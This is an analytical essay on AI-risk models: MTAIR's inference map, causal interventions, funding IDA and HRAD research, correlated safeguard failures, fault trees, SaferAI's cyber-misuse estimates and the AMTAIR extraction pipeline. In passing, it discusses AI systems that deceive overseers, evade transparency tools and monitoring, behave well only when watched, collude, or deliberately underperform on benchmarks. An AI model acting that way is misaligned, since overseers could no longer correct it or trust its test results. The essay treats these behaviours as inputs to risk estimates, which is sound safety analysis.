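A foundation considering a grant for safety research needs to know what the grant would change. MTAIR's arrows instead show what a person should believe after learning something, and the team said the map as a whole was not causal. The two sometimes match, but when they don't, a planner who confuses them can pick the worse option.

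### Seeing and doing

*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with ice cream. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both are more common in hot weather. Someone who learns that sales are high should expect more crime. But closing every ice cream shop would not reduce crime, because it would not make the weather cooler.

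P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when X happens to have the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to that value. On a causal graph, setting X removes every arrow that points to X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes. The rest of the graph stays the same.

If Z stands for the direct causes of X, the adjustment formula gives the effect of setting X:

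P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The formula sums over all the values of Z and weights each case by P(Z = z), because setting X does not change its causes. Someone who only observes X would instead weight each case by P(Z = z | X = x), because seeing X is evidence about its causes.

The textbook applies this to 700 patients who chose whether to take a drug. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it, and among women the figures were 73% and 69%. The drug looks harmful when men and women are counted together, with 78% of those who took it recovering, compared with 83% of those who didn't. This is because most of the people who took it were women, who recovered less often than men with or without it. Weighting the separate rates by the numbers of men and women in the whole group gives a recovery rate of 83% if everyone takes the drug and 78% if nobody does.

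Adjusting for a third variable can give the wrong answer. It would in another version of the story, where the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug affects. The arrow between the drug and the third variable now points the other way, and only someone who knows how the drug works can say which direction is correct.

### A race and a safety budget

In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that developers will race to build HLMI. A race would worry people, so the probability of a large investment in safety research is 0.8 with a race and 0.2 without one.

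| Race? | Safety investment? | Probability of this combination | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With or without a race, investment lowers the probability of misalignment by 0.1. But someone who learns that a large investment has taken place should also conclude that a race is probably under way, with a probability of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This makes the news bad:

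P(misalignment | investment) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

P(misalignment | no investment) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

Now suppose a foundation makes the investment whether or not there is a race. Its decision leaves the probability of a race at 0.5:

P(misalignment | do(investment)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

P(misalignment | do(no investment)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

So seeing the investment goes with 14 percentage points more risk, while making it removes 10.

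A modeller could represent the same beliefs with an arrow from investment to race. Investment would then have a probability of 0.5, and a race would have a probability of 0.8 with investment and 0.2 without. All four rows of the table would stay the same. This arrow would also fit MTAIR's convention, since a large safety budget is evidence of a race.

A planner who read the redrawn arrow as causal would get the sign of the grant's effect wrong. No arrow points to investment in this graph, so there is nothing to adjust for, and the chance of misalignment appears to be the same whether investment is set or only observed. The planner would expect a 52% chance of misalignment with the grant and 38% without it, and would turn the grant down.

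More data about how often these things occur together would not expose the mistake. As *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains, predicting the effect of an intervention takes more information than a probability distribution contains. Here, we would also need to know whether investment causes races. It could if, for example, safety research made AI so much more useful that new competitors joined in. Then the redrawn graph would be correct, and the grant would do harm.

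Simulation software can hide the problem. A Monte Carlo simulation calculates forwards along the arrows, so a user who fixes the value of "investment" changes only the nodes that depend on it. If the arrow runs from race to investment, the result is 0.40, which is the effect of making the investment, but the same step gives 0.52 if the arrow is reversed.

An interviewer can cause the same confusion by asking an expert for the chance of misalignment "if safety investment is large". An expert who imagines reading about the investment in a newspaper would answer 52%, and one who imagines paying for it would answer 40%, even if they agree about everything in the table.

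*The Effects of Interventions* also points out that do-notation assumes no side effects. A drug may work differently on patients who take it against their will. Similarly, a law that forces companies to spend money on safety may achieve less than the same amount spent voluntarily.

### Paying for iterated distillation and amplification

A funder would probably look first at the map's safety-research modules, which the team considered much less finished than the rest. These modules include a path from investment to a safer outcome through iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weak AI systems, so that together they can do more. Developers then train a new system to do what this group can do, and repeat the process with the stronger system.

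In the map, IDA research succeeds only if researchers finish in time, the resulting system is competitive, and its training objective is good. Success would mean having a clear, tested procedure for giving an actual HLMI the right intentions.

The part of the map about timing best supports a claim about funding. When IDA research is ready depends on investment and chance, and the map compares this date with the arrival of HLMI. Another node, "Extra time", allows for a clear warning that HLMI is close, which would bring new ideas or money to safety research. All these arrows can be read as causes, so more money, for example, would bring the results sooner.

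The team was particularly unsure how long such research takes, so it could not say how much a grant would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research is equally likely to take 10, 15 or 20 years, and that HLMI is equally likely to arrive in 8, 12 or 25 years, independently of the research. The researchers finish before HLMI arrives in four of the nine combinations, or 44%. If a grant shortens the research by four years, they finish in time in six, or 67%.

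But the grant might also speed up AI itself, since a method that makes weak systems more capable could be useful to any developer. If this made HLMI arrive three years earlier, the researchers would again finish first in only four cases out of nine, so the grant would not have improved their chances. The team listed such spillovers among the main things it wanted to know about any research agenda. The IDA module, as the team described it, has no arrow from investment in IDA to the date of HLMI.

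Competitiveness has three requirements. Training must not cost too much, the finished system must perform well enough when people use it, and teams of aligned agents must be able to reach any level of ability that a single agent could not. Researchers could work on lowering the costs, but the module doesn't connect investment to them, so it may also understate what a grant could do. Whether teams of agents can reach any level is more like a fact about nature, which a grant could help people discover but not change.

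In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) knew of no leading system trained through IDA, and attributed this to the expense of having people break up every task. This is a reason to lower the probability that IDA will be competitive, but it doesn't settle whether a funder should abandon IDA or pay someone to make it cheaper.

The last requirement is that IDA is "outer aligned at optimum", meaning that every system that does as well as possible on the training objective at least tries to do what its overseer wants. This is already either true or false for any particular version of IDA, but researchers who learned it was false could design a different version.

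Suppose the three requirements are independent and have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. IDA research then has a 6% chance of success. A grant that raises the first probability to 0.45 would increase this chance to 9%. Learning that IDA is outer aligned would increase it to 12%, but no grant can change whether IDA is outer aligned. A funder who looked only for the inputs with the largest effect on the result would still find outer alignment near the top of the list.

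Even successful IDA research would not solve the whole problem, because it deals with choosing the right objective and a mesa-optimizer may learn a different one. In the map, IDA's success makes HLMI more likely to accept correction, which makes people more likely to fix problems as they go. If accepting correction raises the chance that people fix problems from 30% to 70%, the grant's extra three percentage points of success add 0.03 × 0.4, or 1.2 points, to that chance.

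The team wrote a sample description of an imaginary agenda to show researchers what information it wanted from them. The sample gives the agenda a 5% chance of producing a workable procedure within five years and a 10% chance within twenty, rising to 20% and 30% with extra resources. A funder needs this kind of estimate of what their money would change, but a map of claims and evidence can't produce one unless someone enters the numbers.

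One researcher answered the team's request with a real agenda for making HLMI safe if it works like the human brain, but gave no probabilities. The researcher thought the agenda's value depended mostly on whether people would build HLMI this way, and much less on when. A team member replied that calendar time might often not be the most useful way to describe research timelines. The IDA module compares dates, so it would need a different structure to represent this agenda well.

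The safety modules also leave out one major policy, which is coordinating never to build HLMI. The map's logic allows people to avoid misaligned HLMI this way, but the team had not yet modelled successful coordination. A government that wanted to compare a permanent ban with more safety research would have to add the ban to the model.

### Why foundational research was hard to draw

The map's other main research agenda is highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) championed. HRAD researchers try to understand agents that are part of the world they think about and can't work out every consequence of what they believe. Traditional theories of rational choice ignore these limits.

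The team had trouble representing HRAD because people disagreed about how it was supposed to make AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguished four arguments:

- **Incidental utility:** HRAD improves understanding of some safety problems, whether or not it is the most important research.
- **Deconfusion:** people are too confused about agency to align advanced AI, and must first become less confused, even if they never find an exact theory.
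- **Precise specification:** an exact theory of rationality would let people build a safe agent from the ground up.
- **Prediction:** an exact theory would let people predict roughly how any AI system will behave, even one whose inner workings nobody understands.

Supporters of deconfusion compare current AI research to flying a rocket to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. The arguments for an exact theory involve stronger claims. A theory has to work for at least one advanced AI to support precise specification, and for all of them to support prediction, which is much harder.

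These arguments imply different effects of a grant. If HRAD lets people build one safe agent, developers still have to choose that agent over cheaper or more capable systems, so the map would need something like IDA's competitiveness nodes. If HRAD makes every system predictable, developers can keep building what they like and use the theory to check it. If it mainly reduces confusion, it might help by improving other safety methods, and the map would need arrows to those.

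Critics also object to different steps. Some doubt that an exact theory of rationality exists. Others think one could exist but would be too far from real machine learning systems to help align them.

*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, has its odd title because people disagree about what they are disagreeing about. Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and use it in simple laws, whereas an organism's fitness depends on its surroundings in complicated ways. Ngo was sceptical of this view at the time but later wrote that he had come to hold a very similar one. If the map had contained a node for it, his probability would have risen a great deal, but a funder would still not have known which of the four arguments to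 apply.

The team's online discussion of the cases for HRAD did not lead to agreement, so the team drew a simple substitute. In it, success depends on whether HRAD is possible, how difficult it is, and whether researchers finish before HLMI arrives. A single arrow runs from success to "HLMI aligned ahead of time".

Giving each of the four arguments a probability would not have solved the problem. Several can be true together, and Rice and Manheim noted that part of the uncertainty is over which argument is the main reason for pursuing HRAD. That question is about what HRAD's supporters think, so answering it might help people argue more productively but would not change what the research does.

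### Separate routes and shared failures

The map has two routes to safety, alignment ahead of time and correction along the way. The second adds little protection if it fails whenever the first does. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that happens in 10% of cases, the same rate as with a single safeguard.

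Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in ability, early deception, or collusion between AI systems. The three techniques that fit easily into current practice are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) has fewer weaknesses but costs more. Combining debate between AI systems with a method that changes a network's internal representations looked promising, because the two mostly fail under different conditions.

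This work gives reason to doubt that routes to safety are separate, but it doesn't show how strongly their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai relied mainly on argument and called their analysis exploratory. They counted a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance that a technique fails, so two techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail together. They were also inconsistent about IDA, writing that it may be prone to deception and collusion but marking it as resistant to both in their summary table. They did not assess HRAD.

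MTAIR's structure can represent shared failures if their common cause has its own node, with arrows to each technique. The date of HLMI already works this way, because an early arrival makes both IDA and HRAD less likely to be ready. The team recognised that its mostly separate paths did not suit transparency research, which tries to reveal how a network works. Transparency tools could help several techniques at once, for example by improving the feedback that overseers give in training, but those techniques could also fail together if the tools stopped working on larger systems or a deceptive system learned to evade them.

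A missing node of this kind can badly distort a funding decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that HLMI will be good at deceiving its overseers, in which case every technique fails. Otherwise, each technique has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that any single technique fails is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

| Number of techniques | Chance that all fail, if a modeller assumes independence | Actual chance that all fail |
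|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 20.1% |

A funder who assumed independence would expect the third technique to remove 5.6 percentage points of risk, but it would remove only 0.7 points. Making deception less likely would help much more. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that funders often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over more reliable ones.

### What inference arrows are good for

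An arrow that cannot predict the effect of an action can still help people find out what they disagree about. Carlsmith's credences and the superforecasters' medians show how. Carlsmith's six answers give a 5.1% risk of catastrophe. Replacing his answers with the superforecasters', one at a time, has these effects:

| Answer replaced | Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes |
|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 6.3% |
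| Strong incentives | 5.8% |
| Alignment much harder | 7.4% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 2.0% |
| Humanity loses power | 0.6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 2.2% |

The largest crux is whether a costly failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Even without knowing what would cause or prevent such a failure, someone who wanted to bring the two sides closer could see that they should start with this question.

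The table is also a simple sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a result changes when one input changes. The MTAIR team wanted to use its map this way. For example, a planner might ask how the value of an alignment strategy changes if hardware progress speeds up, or if near-term failures are more dangerous than expected. The planner changes a belief about the world and treats the strategy as a separate choice, which avoids confusing the two.

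Using a changed belief to stand for a policy is riskier. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes estimating the value of policies as one advantage of such models, but users of the 2023 model can't select a policy. They have to decide how the policy would move each of the six sliders, which depend on one another.

For example, suppose a research programme lowers the chance that alignment is much harder from 40% to 30%. A user who moves only that slider gets a risk of 3.9% instead of 5.1%. But the programme might solve only the milder cases. Suppose Carlsmith's 40% consists of a 10% chance of mild difficulty, where the probability of large-scale damage is 20%, and a 30% chance of severe difficulty, where it is 80%. This fits his overall figure of 65% for damage. If the programme removes the mild cases, the remaining ones are worse on average, so the user also has to raise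 the damage slider from 65% to 80%. The risk then falls only to 4.7%.

A third use is estimating the value of information, which is how much better a person could expect to choose after learning something. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first is IDA research, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if IDA is outer aligned and otherwise achieve nothing. The probability that IDA is outer aligned is 40%. The second project would lower the risk by 1 point either way.

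Without more information, the funder should choose IDA research, which lowers the risk by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average. If a study could first settle whether IDA is outer aligned, the funder would pay for IDA research only if the answer was "yes":

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 points

The information is therefore worth 0.6 points. A study that is right only 80% of the time would give a correct "yes" with probability 0.32, a wrong "yes" with probability 0.12, and a "no" with probability 0.56. By following the study, the funder would lower the risk by 0.32 × 3 + 0.56 × 1 = 1.52 points, so the study is worth 0.32 points.

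Inference arrows can supply the 40% and show how a study should change it, but not the 3 points and the 1 point, which are effects of the projects. Calculating the value of information therefore also requires causal estimates, unless the person only wants to know how far an answer would shift a forecast.

Resolving a large crux can also fail to help with a particular choice. A funder might raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to 40% on learning that HLMI will seek power, but if the same project is best either way, learning this doesn't help them choose between projects. It might still matter to a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety in total.

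McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who helped them write 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to estimate how much each question would help predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. MTAIR's map could have supported a similar ranking of its own cruxes, but only after experts had supplied numbers. A funder would also have needed to add the available projects and their effects.

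### Evidence that anyone used the model

MTAIR was intended mainly for people who already worked on AI risk. Manheim writes on the index page that the posts are meant first to inform this community and contribute to its discussions, and then to collect feedback. Manheim mentions planning and decision support only as possible uses of the software. In the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, the team also hoped for better discussions and debates. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the series, the team was still asking readers what might be useful and how to proceed.

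The team wanted users to change the model's structure as well as its numbers, but outsiders could not easily work with the 2021 map. The team hoped to release the files after publishing the whole series, or at least to send them to people who asked. Anyone with Windows could view such models in the free version of Analytica, but editing the full map required a licence that the team called expensive.

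The 2023 model was much easier to try. Lumina put it online, where people could enter their own estimates in a web browser. They could also download it and run it in the free version of Analytica, although the model had more than the 101 objects that this version lets people build.

There seems to be no public record of a grant, company policy or law that relied on either model. Funders and officials often don't publish their reasons, so someone may still have used one. But the project had good reason to advertise a success, and the example it chose in 2023 came from a different field.

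The recorded uses were in research and discussion. Rice and Manheim's analysis of HRAD clarified a dispute that the modellers had struggled to draw. A researcher writing a long analysis of interpretability welcomed the team's list of cruxes about transparency and planned to refer to it. The workshop with PIBBSS fellows produced detailed criticism of the 2023 model. Meyer later tried to automate this kind of modelling. These uses fit the project's aim of improving the debate, and none required the map to predict the effect of an action.

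*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses an example from another field, the Rigs-to-Reefs dispute over oil platforms off California. By its account, the parties had been deadlocked for decades before analysts introduced a model, and the state legislature then passed the agreed plan into law almost unanimously as AB 2503.

This account comes from people who promote the method. The agreement and the law are also weaker evidence for the model than they may seem, since costs, political pressure or long negotiation may lead organisations to settle after decades of argument. The article doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the model.

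Even if the model deserves the credit, the Rigs-to-Reefs discussion was about specific options for the platforms, so people could compare what each option would do and disagree about its costs or its effect on marine life. MTAIR's map has many more hypotheses than options. To use it the same way, a funder or government would first have to list its possible actions and add the effects of each one to the map.

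## How do models that separate claims from events compare?

To compare actions, a modeller can build a network mostly from events and leave the arguments about them outside it. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum built such a network in 2016, five years before MTAIR's map, and the research group SaferAI built a quantitative one in 2025. Meyer's AMTAIR starts from arguments, as MTAIR did, but treats the links between them as causal.

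### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum traced how a self-improving machine might take control from humanity and then cause a catastrophe. The nodes in their diagrams stand for events, conditions and decisions. Lines without arrowheads connect a failure to its causes through AND and OR gates. Arrows show influence, and the arrows they describe start from five decisions: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, restrictions built into an AI, and AI systems that restrain other AI systems.

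A catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds a first AI capable of it, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. An AND gate joins all six, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum's condition that superintelligence is possible seems like one of MTAIR's claims. If it is true, it stays true, and none of the decisions they describe affects it. But they kept the arguments about it in the text, so no argument node points to it.

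They also turned a dispute among researchers into events. Some wanted mathematical proof that an AI's goals were safe before anyone switched it on, while others wanted to train its goals during a slow takeoff. The model has a node for the failure of each approach and a third for the failure of any other. Each approach can fail in five ways, such as a flawed theory or sabotage, either before or during takeoff. The bottom of this branch therefore has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 nodes, each with its own arrow from support for safety research. With separate arrows, a funder could assume that money does a lot to prevent flawed theories but little to prevent sabotage.

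Barrett and Baum drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" where they didn't know how safety measures combine. One such gate covers four kinds of measure that developers could build in before takeoff. Developers fail only when all four measures fail if any one is sufficient, but they fail when any one measure fails if all four are necessary. If each measure independently had a 50% chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of overall failure would be 6% in the first case and 94% in the second. Barrett and Baum suggested giving each version of the gate a probability, much as MTAIR did with its rival projections of algorithmic progress.

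They supplied no probabilities of their own. An analyst can use the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome, and to see where people could intervene, but needs numbers to choose between interventions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly says that the broader literature on catastrophic AI risk is hard to use directly for ranking safeguards or setting limits on risk.

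### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe their approach as following "a chronological or causal logic rather than an argumentative logic". (This Barrett is Steve, not Anthony.) They calculate risk by multiplying how often a sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it then does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyberattacks in six steps:

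1. **Choose scenarios.** The categories of attacker, target and method in the methodology paper give 560 combinations. The team kept nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states.
2. **Break each scenario down.** The parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage in dollars. For the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network. An attack succeeds only if the attacker achieves every aim in the scenario.
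3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The team used incident data and had experts check the results. To test this check, it secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** The team picked two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. **Estimate what AI adds.** Experts consider an AI for which a given benchmark task is the hardest it can solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to write a certain kind of malware. They give a best guess, a range, and their confidence in the range.
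6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation runs through a Bayesian network and takes all the numbers in each run from one expert. This avoids the distortion that comes from averaging experts' answers node by node.

Most nodes in these networks are events or quantities, but the benchmark score is evidence. Experts have to infer what else an AI could do from the hardest task it can solve. If a developer trained a model on the answers to BountyBench, its score would rise and so would the calculated damage, although attackers would gain little. If an AI deliberately did badly on the tests, the calculated damage would be too low. The methodology paper predicts that a node for such hidden ability would outweigh every other parameter, because it would raise the risk in all the scenarios. The node would be similar to what MTAIR called meta-uncertainty, and the team has not yet added it.

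### What the cyber models found

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons, in each of two rounds. SaferAI estimates that one such study takes about $10,000 and eight weeks.

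To cover the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimated increase in total risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times the model's.

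Expected yearly damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Leading models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so this higher setting may now be the more relevant one. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI helping more attackers to try, and in others mainly from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging.

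AI lowered the expected damage in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues explain this by noting that the language model predicted current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and that it gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For example, if an attack does $1 million of damage nine times out of ten and $50 million otherwise, the average is $5.9 million. Someone who expects AI to make a typical attack worse might answer "$1 million to $2 million", which leaves out the rare $50 million attack and lowers the average to about $1.5 million. The lower damage estimates therefore probably reflect how the language model answers questions more than how AI affects these attacks.

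An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wider range. Among the human experts, the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

The networks also can't calculate everything that a full Bayesian network could. They give the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, how much one step's success should change the estimate for any other step. MTAIR aimed to let users update any node after learning about any other.

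### Would one direct question do as well?

After SaferAI published its models, a critic suggested instead describing an AI to experts and asking them how much damage it would cause in a year. The critic thought that multiplying the parts together taught people little and left out important feedback. For example, attacks become more common when they pay well, and companies spend more on defence when they lose money.

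Jakub Krys, one of the models' makers, replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had agreed more easily on narrow questions. He also pointed to a textbook that cites three older studies in favour of splitting questions up. He worried that each expert would imagine a different scenario if asked one broad question. A single total also wouldn't show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know. But he wasn't sure that the benefit of splitting would remain after combining the answers, and thought the two methods were worth comparing.

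The critic answered that if experts agree about every part but not about the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combined the parts. Their agreement on the narrow questions would then hide the real dispute.

Estimates of damage can depend heavily on how attackers and defenders respond to AI. Suppose 100 groups each attack ten times a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the total rises to $100 million. If the extra profit also doubles the number of groups, it rises to $200 million. If companies then improve their defences until only 6% of attacks succeed, it falls to $120 million. SaferAI's experts can allow for new attackers when they estimate how many there will be, but the models hold defences constant.

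The critic seems right that a direct question could give a better total, since experts can consider factors the modellers left out. But someone deciding which step of an attack to defend against still needs the breakdown. Asking for both would take little extra effort, and a large gap between the answers would suggest that the model is missing something important.

### AMTAIR's pipeline

AMTAIR takes its probabilities from texts. A language model first reads a document and lists its propositions in ArgDown, an existing notation for arguments. The conclusion comes first, and the statements that bear on it are indented below, with a plus if they support it or a minus if they oppose it. A program then writes a question for each probability, and the language model answers from the text. Meyer stores the answers in BayesDown, his extension of ArgDown, and software uses it to build a Bayesian network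 and an interactive diagram.

His simplest test is a short passage about a lawn, in which rain makes the grass wet, so does the sprinkler, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The system produces three nodes and 18 questions, although seven numbers would be enough. There are separate questions for the chance that each proposition is true and the chance that it is false, as well as questions about overall probabilities that the system could calculate. The system converts "usually don't" to a probability of about 1%, though many readers would understand it as 10% or 20%.

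The extra numbers can contradict each other. An example in Meyer's chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* gives existential catastrophe a probability of 5%. It also gives human disempowerment a probability of 20%, and catastrophe a probability of 95% if humans are disempowered and 0.1% if they aren't. The last three figures imply a 19% chance of catastrophe, not 5%. Meyer leaves detecting such conflicts to a future version.

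If a text doesn't give a probability, the system assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a true-or-false proposition with no other information. Meyer calls these estimates conservative, but 50% is a strong claim about an unlikely event. If an author mentions a remote possibility without a number, the resulting network may give it a 50% chance.

The main test was Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Meyer reports that the system extracted it successfully and reduced weeks of work to minutes, though he describes extraction as imperfect and validation as preliminary. The *Bucknall Case Study* in his appendix works through a different paper by hand, for comparison with a human reading. When he discusses how the system handles vague language, he describes what assessments "would likely reveal" and leaves full validation to future work. The language model may extract a different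 structure from the same text on another run, even on its least random setting. These tests show that the system can turn a long argument into a network, but they are weaker evidence that the network is faithful to the argument.

Checking against the original matters even for explicit numbers. Meyer's chapter introduces Carlsmith's argument with six premises, listing their probabilities as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and the total as about 5%. The six probabilities multiply to 6.4%, and only the third and fourth match Carlsmith's 2021 credences.

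### When "supports" becomes "causes"

In ordinary ArgDown, a plus sign means that the lower statement is a reason to believe the upper one. Meyer kept the sign but changed its meaning to causal influence, explaining that "we're not just mapping what follows from what, but what causes what". The system looks for phrases such as "leads to" and "results in", which usually describe causes. Writers also support their conclusions with evidence, but Meyer's version has no separate sign for that, so the language model must either leave the evidence out or record it as a cause.

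Suppose an essay argues that somebody will probably deploy a misaligned system, because testers have already caught models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. Turning this reason into probabilities requires the chance of such a deployment if testers have caught these models and the chance if they haven't. The essay gives neither number, so suppose the language model supplies 60% and 30%. These numbers may fairly describe the essay's reasoning, since the discovery is a reason to worry.

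This becomes a problem when someone uses the network to evaluate a policy, as Meyer intends. If a government banned such tests, testers would no longer catch anything, so a user might set that node to "false" and see the estimated risk fall from 60% to 30%. The ban would actually remove a safeguard and probably raise the risk.

In his *Discussion* chapter, Meyer observes that when the system fails to distinguish a claim that supports another from one that is merely related to it, the original text is often ambiguous too. These failures are useful because they show an editor which sentences to clarify. His design also lets a person check the structure before the system adds probabilities. That check would be a good time to ask, for each link, whether changing the first item would change the second.

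### "A misaligned system is deployed" in four designs

| Design | How it represents the proposition | Where the number comes from | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAIR | A chain of nodes about misalignment and failed oversight, with evidence from evolution, firms and machine learning | Credences of users or experts | Find the beliefs behind a disagreement |
| Fault tree | Somebody builds the AI, and every attempt to make its goals safe fails | No number | Find places to intervene |
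| Scenario model | An early event in a sequence that ends in measurable harm | Past data and expert estimates, linked to test results | Compare safeguards by the harm they prevent |
| AMTAIR | A statement in somebody's text, with that person's reasons as its inputs | A language model's reading of the text | Compare what different authors believe |

The scenario row is hypothetical, because SaferAI's nine published models are about people misusing AI. Murray and colleagues think their method also suits loss of control, although that risk doesn't exist without AI and so has no baseline. Krys has since said that SaferAI is taking a much more qualitative approach to loss of control.

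If somebody built such a model, it might assume that companies deploy 20 powerful systems a year, that 5% of them are misaligned, and that tests miss 10% of the misaligned ones. The expected number of misaligned deployments would be 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. But an expert who supplies the 5% has to take a position on mesa-optimizers and deception, which MTAIR covers in its claim nodes. A model without those nodes would still depend on the expert's position but wouldn't show it.

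### A two-layer design

A modeller could instead keep the claims but store them in a separate layer. The first layer would be a causal model of events, with nodes for the available actions, as in Barrett and Baum's diagrams. The second would record the reasons for each number in the first: the claim, the evidence for it, who accepts it, and what the number would be if the claim were true and if it were false. SaferAI already collects part of this record when it asks experts to explain their estimates.

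The 10% of misaligned systems that tests miss could depend on whether AI systems can reliably tell when someone is testing them. For example, tests might miss 30% if the systems can tell and 5% if they can't. Someone with 20% credence that they can tell gets 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%. Someone with 60% credence gets 20%, and so expects twice as many misaligned deployments. The two people can see that they agree about everything else and that this claim is their crux, which is what MTAIR's map was meant to show.

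The separation also helps a planner see what an action can change. Hiring a second team of testers would change the first layer, and someone would have to estimate how many more misaligned systems the team would catch. A study of whether AI systems recognise tests would change the credence in the second layer. It would improve the forecast, but the tests would not improve until someone used the findings to redesign them.

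The second layer can't be just a set of notes, because one claim may affect several numbers. Suppose the company also monitors systems after deployment, and systems that can recognise tests can often evade the monitoring too. The two safeguards then tend to fail together, so a user can't multiply their failure rates. In each run, the software has to decide once whether the claim is true and use that answer everywhere. Mathematically, the two layers then form one joint distribution again, as in MTAIR, but every arrow is labelled to show whether a planner can act through it.

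This design would take much more work. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, an expert gave 50 estimates per round. If each estimate depended on three true-or-false claims, the expert would have to give it for all eight combinations, making 400 estimates in total. Modellers would have to limit the second layer to the few claims that people dispute most and change the result most. A system like AMTAIR could draft the records from published arguments, and people could then check them.

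Some of MTAIR's broadest claims would also be hard to fit into a model that separates claims from events. Someone including the claim that the human neocortex is uniform would have to state which number in the causal model it changes (perhaps the years between HLMI and a much more capable system) and by how much. To represent someone who rejects the causal model altogether, the modeller would have to build a different first layer and give it its own probability.
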